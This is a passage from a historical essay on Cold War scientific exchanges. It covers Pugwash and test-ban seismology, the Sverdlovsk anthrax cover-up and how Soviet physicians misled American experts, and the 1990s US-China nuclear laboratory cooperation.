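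Some participants had good access to their governments. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went to a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. Alexander Topchiev, who attended the first meeting, was a leading official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. But Soviet scientists needed permission to travel, so the Kremlin had approved the participants who had access to it. Rotblat said in 1998 that a few had obviously come to promote the party line, while most behaved as genuine scientists.

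Much of the praise for Pugwash comes from sympathisers. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the American bomb project, said in 1965 that Pugwash had played an essential part in the partial test ban of 1963. His statement is weak evidence because he had lost his security clearance in 1954 and took no part in the negotiations.

### The Geneva Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to monitor a ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but then gave way. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with delegates from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. The physicist James Fisk chaired the Western delegation. According to Barth's *Science and Politics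 in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Fisk's two American colleagues were Robert Bacher, a moderate supporter of a ban, and Ernest Lawrence, an opponent. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet team.

Moscow also sent a senior diplomat. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, sent only junior advisers because he saw the task as purely technical. Jacobson and Stein (1966) show in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that this was a mistake, because no detection network could catch every explosion and nobody had told the American scientists how large a secret test their government was willing to miss.

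The experts' method for telling bombs from earthquakes relied on the "first motion" of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some of them. The Western scientists wanted a clear reading from at least five stations, and calculated that reliable identification down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Both sides then relaxed the target to five kilotons and accepted a British design with 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. It would identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion and leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year, which inspectors might have to investigate on site.

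Many American delegates had arrived believing that Moscow wanted a ban it could evade. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, Scoville reports that all the Western delegates with whom the subject came up had changed their minds by the end. He reasoned that a government planning to cheat would want an insensitive network, whereas the Soviet scientists pressed for one that could detect a one-kiloton explosion. But they also proposed far too few stations to achieve this, which weakens his argument. Their concessions are stronger evidence that Moscow was not planning to cheat. They accepted 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory, each with a staff of at least 30, as well as foreign observers on Soviet sampling flights and the principle of inspecting suspicious sites. The report was not binding, however, and the National Security Archive notes that it left unclear who would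 work at the posts and how the controlling organisation would decide on an inspection.

Scoville also predicted that if the Soviet Union wanted to test during a moratorium, it would end the moratorium openly rather than risk discovery. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, and on 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union openly resumed testing in the atmosphere, as he had predicted. But the new series was so large that preparations must have begun while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating.

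### How new data undid the agreement

The experts had extrapolated from one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more in Nevada. The seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as American scientists had expected from Rainier, and the first motion was harder to read. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, officials discussed the conclusion in December that what the experts had written about five-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to 20-kiloton ones. The officials decided to tell the Soviet delegation privately before publishing anything, despite the risk of a leak. James Wadsworth, the US negotiator, expected the Soviets to suspect American motives at first but thought they would probably accept the data in the end.

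He was too optimistic. The measurements came from American instruments recording American bombs, and they implied that more foreigners would have to inspect Soviet territory. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the measurements. Meanwhile Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation who opposed a ban, worked out how a country might hide a test. His theory implied that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker, so that a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion.

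When Soviet seismologists finally agreed to discuss the data in November 1959, the two delegations disagreed about almost everything. Fedorov's team argued that the Americans had used the wrong seismograph. They also wanted to exclude readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans kept those readings, which lowered their estimate of the explosion's magnitude. The table compares the two sides' estimates for a one-kiloton explosion, taken from Barth, with values calculated from later measurements reported by Richards and Zavales in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996).

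| Basis of estimate | Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|
| American scientists, 1959 | 3.65 |
| Soviet scientists, 1959 | 4.20 |
| Later data, Nevada | 3.92 |
| Later data, main Soviet test site | 4.45 |

Earthquakes become about ten times more common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so a gap of 0.55 means about 3.5 times as many earthquakes to tell apart from bombs. The Americans expected 25,000 such earthquakes a year worldwide, while the Soviet scientists first said 7,400 and later 3,000.

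Seismologists have changed their magnitude scales since 1959, so the comparison is rough, but the correct value for Nevada seems to be about halfway between the two estimates. Explosions at the main Soviet site turned out to be easier to detect than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the number was clearly close to zero.

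Barth finds no sign in the transcripts that either side argued in bad faith. But every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a ban, defended Latter's cavity theory in front of the Soviet delegation, which should have been convincing because the theory weakened the case for a ban. Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists seemed stunned, because the theory implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a vast scale. They eventually conceded that the theory was sound but doubted that it would work in practice. Tests with chemical explosives in 1960 largely supported it, though the reduction was by a factor of less than 300.

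Americans were just as reluctant to believe Soviet data. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, and Soviet scientists reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Latter refused to accept this because the Soviets had supplied no supporting details. Richards and Zavales consider the claim entirely plausible today. The reported result was also an early hint that the rock under different test sites carries seismic waves differently, which mattered a great deal in the 1980s.

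More talks did not settle the question. After 1959 the US government increased its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold and set up about 125 standard seismic stations around the world. Evidence from these stations and from hundreds of later explosions gradually showed how pessimistic the American estimates had been.

### Two to four inspections

By 1962 diplomats were arguing mainly about how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow. Moscow had offered three in 1960, when the West wanted 20, but withdrew the offer in November 1961. Llewellyn Thompson, the departing US ambassador, thought in July 1962 that Khrushchev would accept one or two at most and probably none. In a cable quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he attributed this to Khrushchev's obsession with the idea that Americans wanted to locate his missiles.

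On 19 December 1962, however, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting inspections again. He claimed that Arthur Dean, the US negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, on 30 October that two to four a year would be enough. Dean denied this, saying he had told Kuznetsov that two or three would not be enough and had mentioned eight to ten as the number the West would accept.

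Soviet delegates then cited other conversations, saying that Wiesner had met Fedorov informally in Washington and New York in the second half of October and told him that a quota of two or three would open the way to a treaty. American delegates replied that no "official representative" had called such a figure acceptable. Jacobson and Stein point out that the American delegates never denied the Soviet account of what Wiesner had said, and that some American officials admitted the Soviets might honestly have misunderstood.

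Khrushchev may have known the American position and used the conversations as a bargaining tactic, since he had used the figure of two or three himself before. But he later told the American editor Norman Cousins that he felt betrayed. He said he had assured opponents at home that this one concession would be enough, and could not go back to them for another. Kennedy corrected the figure within nine days, but that was too late if Khrushchev had already given them that assurance.

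An adviser's informal suggestion is useful only if the listener understands that the president has not agreed to it. Fedorov had reason to take Wiesner seriously because Wiesner worked in the White House, but the better an intermediary's access, the easier it is to mistake his suggestion for an offer. The two governments apparently had no agreed written record of what was said to check their versions against.

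The misunderstanding may have helped briefly, because it gave Khrushchev a reason to accept any inspections. Kennedy was delighted by the letter. But in private talks the following month, the Soviet side insisted on settling the number of inspections first, while the Americans wanted to discuss how they would work, including the area that inspectors could search. The United States eventually came down to seven inspections, but the Soviet Union refused to go above three. A former scientist at the US arms control agency recalls, in an account published by the Nuclear Museum, that he and two colleagues had concluded that the United States needed at least seven.

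Jacobson and Stein doubt that a gap of four inspections explains the failure, given that Moscow would not discuss inspection procedures. Republicans in Congress were also organising against any deal for three inspections. The disputed inspections were meant to check earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests, but in hindsight there were hardly any such earthquakes at five kilotons and above.

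### Sealed seismic stations

Pugwash had produced a different proposal in September 1962, when three American and three Soviet scientists signed a public recommendation for automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". Each would record earth tremors inside a sealed container, so that the host country could not alter the results without leaving traces. The stations were meant to provide readings that did not depend on Soviet honesty, without foreign crews who might spy.

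Both governments took up the idea. They exchanged lists of 76 American and 73 Soviet seismic stations that might form a network, agreed on three sites for automatic stations in each country, and shared data on the background noise at those sites. But the United States wanted at least seven automatic stations on Soviet territory, and Moscow would allow only three. Kennedy pointed out that none of the three American signatories was a seismologist and that they had acted as private citizens. Although the proposal was in a signed document, Khrushchev credited it to English scientists, while the Americans understood that Soviet scientists had introduced it.

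Still, unlike Wiesner's conversations, the proposal was in writing, so both governments could examine it, count the stations and object to particular sites. Nobody had to guess whether the scientists were speaking for a president.

In 1963 the governments settled for a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water. Underground testing continued at an average of about one explosion a week for the next thirty years.

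### The Kazakhstan stations and the joint experiment

Another treaty in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Timerbaev (2007), a former Soviet diplomat, explains in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that missiles carrying several warheads had greatly reduced the need for very large tests. Neither side was giving up much, but the United States did not ratify the treaty. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit.

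Some of the suspicion came from differences in geology between the test sites. By the formulas that Richards and Zavales report, a legal 150-kiloton explosion at the main Soviet site would have a seismic magnitude of about 6.1. An explosion in Nevada would need to be roughly 470 kilotons to reach the same magnitude. American analysts made some allowance for the difference but disagreed about how much to make, and they had no instruments near the Soviet site to resolve the disagreement.

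On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives two aims: to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, and to improve estimates of the size of explosions. American university researchers set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. One station stood at Karkaralinsk, about 180 miles from the Soviet test site. Americans staffed one of the three and Soviet scientists the other two. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), a paper with both American and Soviet authors, describes equipment built to the standard of a planned global network, which made the readings useful to seismologists elsewhere.

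The stations could record earthquakes, background noise and chemical explosions. In September 1987 the researchers set off three large chemical explosions to test the stations' sensitivity and see how well high-frequency waves travelled through the region. But when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing that year, the Americans had to switch off their instruments before each nuclear test. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* reported one order to keep them off for at least three days. The order revealed the approximate date of the test, and NRDC's Jacob Scherr used the pattern to publicly predict a later one.

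The project showed how quiet the rock was and how far small signals travelled, both of which affect whether monitors can detect a secret test. It could not measure the yield of a Soviet bomb. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who ran the project, suggested in 1986 that Moscow might not want Americans to make such precise measurements.

The official joint experiment of 1988 measured the yields of two explosions, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. One method used a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast it did so indicated the yield. Governments could then compare this yield with the seismic magnitude and correct the formula for converting magnitude to yield at each site.

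The NRDC project had already shown that Moscow would admit American scientists and instruments to a closed region, which probably made the official visit easier to imagine. But the fact that the project came first does not prove that it caused the experiment. Both governments wanted a way to check the 150-kiloton limit, and they ratified the 1974 treaty in 1990 after agreeing on new verification rules. Measuring the size of a large, announced explosion is also a different problem from detecting a small, secret one.

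### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts changed Soviet policy. In his account, foreign scientists and doctors supplied arguments and proposals, and well-placed Soviet colleagues, such as Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist, took them to the leadership. These ideas had no effect under an unsympathetic leader, but because the state was centralised, a leader who was persuaded could act on them quickly, even against military objections.

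Other scholars credit different causes. Archie Brown, in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), emphasises Gorbachev's own convictions and the powers of his office. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that the Soviet Union, with its economy stagnating, could no longer afford to compete with the West.

The economic explanation fits large cuts in troops and weapons better than it fits this case. Pausing nuclear tests saved relatively little money, and economic decline does not explain why a government would let an environmental group install seismometers in Kazakhstan. A Soviet document supports Evangelista's argument. In *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the Soviet leadership instructed its foreign ministry to tell Washington that it supported an agreement the scientists had already reached.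 It made that decision on 9 July, the day the first station went up, so the scientists had evidently devised the scheme before the leadership formally endorsed it.

It is not clear that the scientists changed Gorbachev's mind about testing. He had declared a moratorium in August 1985, ten months before they signed their agreement, and wanted to show that a ban was practicable. Evangelista traces the influence of Western activists back to the moratorium, but their influence on that decision is harder to separate from Gorbachev's own wish for better relations. In 1962, Pugwash had proposed placing foreign-designed instruments on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev had agreed to three stations without an American crew. Gorbachev also agreed to three, but let Americans live beside one of them. The scientists' contribution was similar in both cases, which suggests that the main difference was the leader.

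Nor did openness about earthquakes mean openness about weapons in general, since the deception over Sverdlovsk continued.

The contacts had much less effect on Washington, whose technical error was more persistent. In July 1986 *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported that the Reagan administration was refusing to stop testing partly because it considered a ban impossible to verify. American seismologists had spent two decades gathering evidence that detection was much easier than their government had believed in 1959. But like any participant returning from a closed meeting, they had trouble passing on what they knew, and the United States went on testing until 1992.

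## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak: expert exchanges that carried a false account

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. Its bacterium can survive in soil for years as a spore, and people catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. The route mattered because infected meat would mean poor hygiene, while inhaled spores would point to Compound 19, a military microbiology institute in the city. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and production of such weapons.

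In January 1980 *Posev*, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt, published an anonymous account of an explosion at a military site and about a thousand deaths. The US embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation in March. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied within days that people had eaten meat from sick animals, sold in breach of veterinary rules. By then, leaks from the White House had led to public accusations of a treaty violation, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988). Through the 1980s, Washington kept to its theory of a weapons accident, while Moscow continued to blame the meat.

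Washington was right about the source. Yet between 1986 and 1988 Soviet physicians persuaded several well-qualified American scientists that it was probably wrong.

### How the account reached American scientists

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had advised the US government's investigation in 1980 and had been asking Soviet officials for more information ever since. In June 1986 he tried again through the secretary-general of Pugwash, and in August he spent three days in Moscow with four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister, had run the response. Vladimir Nikiforov had treated the patients, helped by his assistant Olga Yampolskaya, and Ivan Bezdenezhnykh had traced the source.

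According to Meselson's *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986), they blamed the outbreak on a single 29-ton lot of bone meal, an animal feed that a plant at nearby Aramil had failed to sterilise properly. They said the feed went on sale on 25 March, the first animal fell ill on 29 March and the first patients reached hospital on 4 April. Nikiforov showed 14 colour photographs from autopsies. Meselson left with one of the photographs, original warning leaflets, the names of foreigners who had been in the city and a report that Burgasov had signed in May 1979.

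In October a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences met its Soviet counterpart in Moscow for closed talks on biological weapons. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, led the Americans. The National Academy of Sciences (1986) recorded in a summary marked "privileged" that Nikiforov lectured for two hours with autopsy slides, then answered questions with Yampolskaya for another two. The talks were closer to track 1.5 than track two because officials from the Soviet foreign and defence ministries also attended, though the one from the Defence Ministry did not speak.

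In April 1988 Burgasov, Nikiforov and a third physician repeated the account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists. A panel of American experts questioned them.

### Why competent people believed it

Most of what the physicians said was true. The table compares their main claims with the findings of *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), which eventually settled the matter.

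| Subject | Soviet physicians, 1986–1988 | Evidence by 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 64 | At least 66 |
| Cause of the deaths | Infected meat | Inhaled spores |
| Cluster at a ceramics factory | The factory sold meat from an infected carcass | The factory lay downwind of Compound 19 |
| Sick livestock south of the city | Contaminated bone meal | The affected villages lay further along the same line |
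| Military cases | None | Five reservists, and ten residents of two military compounds |

The physicians' death toll was far closer to the truth than *Posev*'s. The roadblocks, the leaflets and the burning of suspect meat had also happened, so checking them confirmed the epidemic but gave no evidence of its cause.

The story also fitted what was known about anthrax. The Sverdlovsk region had a long history of the disease in livestock. In 1952 a single badly sterilised lot of imported bone meal had infected hundreds of pigs in Ohio and neighbouring states, and in 1927 infected sausage had apparently killed 27 people in the Russian city of Yaroslavl. The meat story even explained better than the rival account why hardly any children had fallen ill. The physicians said that children ate their main meals at school, where the meat was inspected. In 1994 Meselson and colleagues could not explain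 the absence of young victims.

The account was also easier to believe because it made Moscow look bad. Moscow blamed a state plant that kept no sterilisation records and a veterinary service that failed to supervise private traders. Lederberg remarked on how embarrassing this must be. But admitting negligence at a bone-meal plant was much less damaging than admitting a breach of the weapons convention, so the story made good cover.

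Washington's own conduct made the false account easier to believe. Much of its evidence was classified, so outside scientists could not evaluate it. Washington had also accused Soviet allies in Southeast Asia of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain", which Meselson and others concluded was bee droppings.

In his notes on the October meeting, Lederberg (1986) wrote that none of the medical evidence bore on what the military site did. Two weeks later, in the memo *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance* (Lederberg, 1986), he called the Soviet account "very likely to be true". He advised the US government to stop citing the epidemic as evidence of a violation but to keep pressing for answers about the secret facilities. Meselson went somewhat further in 1988. He called the account plausible and thought that more Soviet documents could remove any reasonable doubt that the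 outbreak was natural, though he too wanted Moscow to open the site.

The US government was not persuaded. President Reagan had told Congress in December 1987 that the Soviet account was "inconsistent with information available to us". *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988) shows that a senior intelligence officer reported the Washington presentation to the deputy director of central intelligence two days after it took place, so the new information reached the government quickly. If the government had given it more weight, American policy would have become less accurate.

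### What the physicians left out

The Americans never received the patients' case records or a list of where each victim had lived and worked, and they could not visit Sverdlovsk. When asked what the military site was for, Burgasov referred the question to the Defence Ministry. The Soviet Union acknowledged the site in an official declaration, one of the confidence-building measures that members of the convention had agreed on in 1986, but said it held no pathogens.

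Some of what the physicians said deserved harder questioning. In August they told Meselson that no two patients came from the same household, which is odd if families were sharing infected meat. In October Nikiforov recalled that perhaps ten families had more than one case. The academy's summary lists his recollection as new information but does not mention that it contradicts the August account.

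There was also a simple way to test the explanation for the factory cases, which was to check when the workers fell ill. The infected carcass arrived on 8 April. By then, 22 patients had already gone to hospital, and if any of them worked at the factory, meat from that carcass could not have infected them.

The medical evidence against inhalation anthrax was weaker than it looked. Nikiforov told Lederberg that the distinctive sign of the disease was damage to the lung tissue, which he had not seen in Sverdlovsk. But inhaled spores often leave the lung tissue largely intact and do the most damage to the lymph nodes in the chest. Meselson's August 1986 memo records blackened nodes around both the lungs and the intestines.

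### The map and the wind

From 1990, Russian newspapers published interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted that tainted meat had caused the outbreak. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, became president of Russia in 1991 and ordered an inquiry. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, so outsiders could not check the claim, and the head of the committee he had set up to oversee biological disarmament then cast doubt on it.

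Meselson's team went to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team pieced together the cases from other sources, including gravestones, hospital lists, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a government list of 68 dead drawn up to compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with the families and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their relatives, to find out where each patient had been before falling ill.

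The autopsy findings came out first, in March 1993, when Russian pathologists who had examined the bodies in 1979 published evidence with colleagues that the victims had inhaled spores, as Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*. The findings undermined the meat story but did not show where the spores had come from.

The team mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the first week of April. Sixty were in a strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended reserve classes at an army base inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home each evening.

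The wind at the city's airport blew along the strip from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. that Monday, but did so in fewer than 2% of readings during the rest of April. The first patients fell ill two days later, on 4 April. The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis of anthrax came on 5 April, but if the meat story were true, the animals would have fallen ill before the people. Other documents mention two earlier animal losses but do not establish that anthrax was the cause.

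A drifting cloud widens as it thins, which answered the objection that people close to Compound 19 should have been hit hardest if the spores came from there. The team calculated that the dose on the cloud's centre line fell 40-fold between 0.3 and 3 km downwind, while the total dose across its width fell only fourfold. Experiments on monkeys had also shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks. This could explain why people went on falling ill until mid-May, which had seemed too long for a release on a single day.

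The leak may have been tiny. At the factory's pipe workshop, 2.8 km downwind, about 2% of the workers died. Meselson and colleagues started from a US Defense Department estimate that about 8,000 inhaled spores would kill half the people exposed. Using the variation in susceptibility measured in monkeys, the dose *d* that kills 2% is given by

log₁₀ *d* = log₁₀ 8,000 − 2.05 / 0.7 ≈ 0.97,

or about nine spores. Here 2.05 is the number of standard deviations below the average that corresponds to 2%, and 0.7 describes how steeply deaths rise with dose. To deliver nine spores at that distance, Compound 19 would have had to release about 4 billion, which weigh a few milligrams. Less sensitive assumptions gave a figure 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

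Such a small quantity does not by itself prove weapons production. The 1994 paper established where and when the spores escaped, but not what Compound 19 was doing with them. Its staff had told Russian journalists that they were working on a vaccine. Kanatzhan Alibekov later wrote that the site made tons of powdered anthrax a year for use in missiles. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the Soviet weapons programme. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* notes that his account of the accident came from colleagues. He dates it to 30 March, which does not match the wind evidence.

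### Did the speakers know?

Some of the deception was deliberate and came from Soviet leaders. Documents published by Hoffman (2010) show that in the last years of the Cold War they debated how to keep concealing the weapons programme. The physicians who met the Americans did not necessarily know about the deception.

Yampolskaya probably did not know the account was false. She told Lederberg that she knew no details of how the disease had spread until she heard Bezdenezhnykh explain it to Meselson, and that this was also her first hint that the epidemic was politically sensitive. She later co-authored the 1994 paper that refuted the account. Nikiforov said he knew of no military involvement and, like Yampolskaya, had no case records. He may have sincerely misread the autopsies or suspected more than he said.

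Burgasov had the widest view of the response and the most reason to know what to avoid. But he later gave Meselson's team documents on the livestock deaths, as someone who believed the meat story might well have done. What he and Nikiforov privately knew is still unsettled. Bezdenezhnykh, who knew most about how the cases had been traced, died within weeks of meeting Meselson.

Most of the Soviet academy's delegates had even less to hide, because they learned of Sverdlovsk from a briefing about a week before the Americans arrived.

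Lederberg had very little doubt that the two doctors were describing their own experience of an epidemic of intestinal anthrax. He was right that they had lived through an epidemic, but wrong to treat their evident honesty as support for a claim about its cause, which they were in no position to know. A guilty government can send honest witnesses as easily as an innocent one can, so the imitation rate in the formula for updating beliefs is close to 1, and the doctors' sincerity should barely change the listener's beliefs. It is more useful to ask whether the speaker would have found out if the claim were false. Yampolskaya was treating patients at a civilian hospital and would not have learned of a leak at Compound 19.

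### Access, and the evidence that was already available

Defenders of the exchanges can point out that some participants helped make the later investigation possible. When the two academies met again in Washington in May 1988, the Soviet delegation included Alexei Yablokov, a biologist, and Sergei Prozorovsky, an epidemiologist. Prozorovsky admitted there that Soviet health statistics had been "suppressed and distorted", according to the National Academy of Sciences (1988). Yablokov later became Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health, and his letters of introduction helped Meselson's team in Sverdlovsk. Two Americans from the 1988 meeting, Alexander Langmuir and Alexis Shelokov, joined the team.

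These contacts were clearly useful, but only after the political system changed. Meselson reached Sverdlovsk six years after his first visit to Moscow, and the Soviet Union collapsed in between. During those years, the contacts gave a false account scientific respectability.

Some of the decisive evidence had been available throughout. The airport's wind readings were in an archive in Boulder, Colorado. Émigrés quoted in the New York Times in 1980 had said that the village of Kashino lay in the path of the cloud. Lederberg showed the article to Nikiforov, who said he had never heard of the place. In the 1990s Meselson's team found veterinary reports of anthrax in three sheep at Kashino.

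Compound 19, the ceramics factory and Kashino lie roughly on a line. With a good map, an analyst in 1986 could have drawn that line and looked for a day shortly before 4 April when the wind blew along it. Finding one would have been a strong hint, though not proof, but this is easier to see in hindsight. Meselson's memo has a question mark beside the factory's location.

A list of victims' home and work addresses would have been far more useful, and independent pathologists could have re-examined the autopsy tissue. Lederberg did suggest interviewing survivors and victims' families, but he wanted to learn more about the course of the disease, whereas Guillemin's interviewers asked where the patients had been.

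## American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s

Between 1995 and 1998, scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, worked on joint projects with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear warheads. They mostly discussed how to guard and keep count of uranium and plutonium. The exchange ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A slower series of talks between a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese scientists continued despite the scandal.

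### The visits that came first

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes the origins of the exchange in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). He helped create the exchange, so he is defending his own work. Most of the early contacts went through Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai whose ties to the weapons programme were little known. In 1982 Yang got Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, into the Lop Nur test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took pieces of rock home for his old colleagues to analyse. Five more Americans went in 1990, three of them connected with foreign intelligence analysis.

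As at the Soviet test site, estimates of an explosion's size depended on the local rock. What the visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels did not depend on anyone in China telling the truth, and according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), it later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely.

China was collecting information too. *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964-1996*, published in Physics Today, describes five Chinese scientists who visited in the late 1980s and "seemed to be jolly academic tourists" but turned out to be leading weapons scientists.

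In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to CAEP's headquarters in Mianyang, in Sichuan province. Chinese weapons scientists told him that year that China would sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but wanted to carry out a few more first, which they said would make its weapons safer. China signed in 1996, as they had said it would, but their explanation of the tests was at best incomplete. Hecker cites a 2025 book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which says that a test on 7 October 1994 tried out principles for a new generation of warheads, a step towards missiles that carry several warheads each. Hecker's group was in Mianyang that week and did not know about the test. China says that another test, in July 1996, did involve a safer explosive.

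### What the two governments allowed

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the US Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, to begin scientific contacts with China on arms control and nonproliferation. The laboratories' directors formally proposed the contacts to the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) in January 1995, and CAEP accepted. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) describes how each side supervised the program. The State Department chaired an oversight group with officials from the Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency and two White House offices. On the Chinese side, a steering committee of CAEP scientists answered to the military commission that ran weapons research.

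Scientists suggested projects, and the Energy Department approved each one in advance. In 1995 the oversight group allowed four subjects, and it later added a fifth, the control of nuclear exports:

- the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material
- atmospheric science relevant to nonproliferation
- technology for monitoring nuclear materials and processes
- technical problems in monitoring a test ban.

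Hecker had wanted the programme to include basic research and warhead safety. His team had concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off the conventional explosive at a single point. The State Department kept the programme narrower, and Hecker says Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons designers as a result.

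Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist, sets out the security rules in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Chinese visitors could not enter areas where staff did classified work, except for the director's office, where protocol required a visit. Counterintelligence officers checked the visitors' backgrounds, warned the American scientists what to expect and questioned them afterwards. Americans travelling to China stayed together, booked their own hotels, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. The US embassy had to approve each trip.

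The programme was heavily supervised but very small. At its peak, it funded the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. No money passed between the United States and China, whereas the United States was paying for much of the work in Russia.

Two Chinese institutes declined a joint study that the Americans proposed in 1996. It would have examined the seismic waves from mining blasts in both countries to help monitors tell such blasts from nuclear tests. CAEP said this was outside its work. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had analysed China's nuclear tests, feared that the data might reveal the yields of past tests.

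### The Beijing demonstration

The largest project was a working model of a secure nuclear store, which opened in July 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body outside Beijing. CAEP and all three American laboratories took part. The Chinese side provided a vault-like room, real nuclear material and instruments that measure the amount of uranium or plutonium in a container without opening it. The Americans provided intrusion sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and accounting software. Nuclear managers and officials could see how the parts worked together. The scientists also published a guide to the technology in English and Chinese.

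The demonstration showed that the equipment worked and that two rival weapons establishments could install it together, but not how China protected the material in its own bombs. Hecker had found security at the same civilian institute lax or non-existent in 1994, so the hosts had a good deal to learn. However, the Americans could not check whether CAEP adopted the methods at its closed sites.

The Americans learned more about how the Chinese system worked at a workshop on export controls in August 1997. Eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. At the end, a CAEP representative said that his colleagues knew which technologies were critical and that "the government has to listen to us". The US embassy called the workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment. Prindle admits that passing on such knowledge within the United States was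 difficult, as it usually is.

### The accusations of 1999

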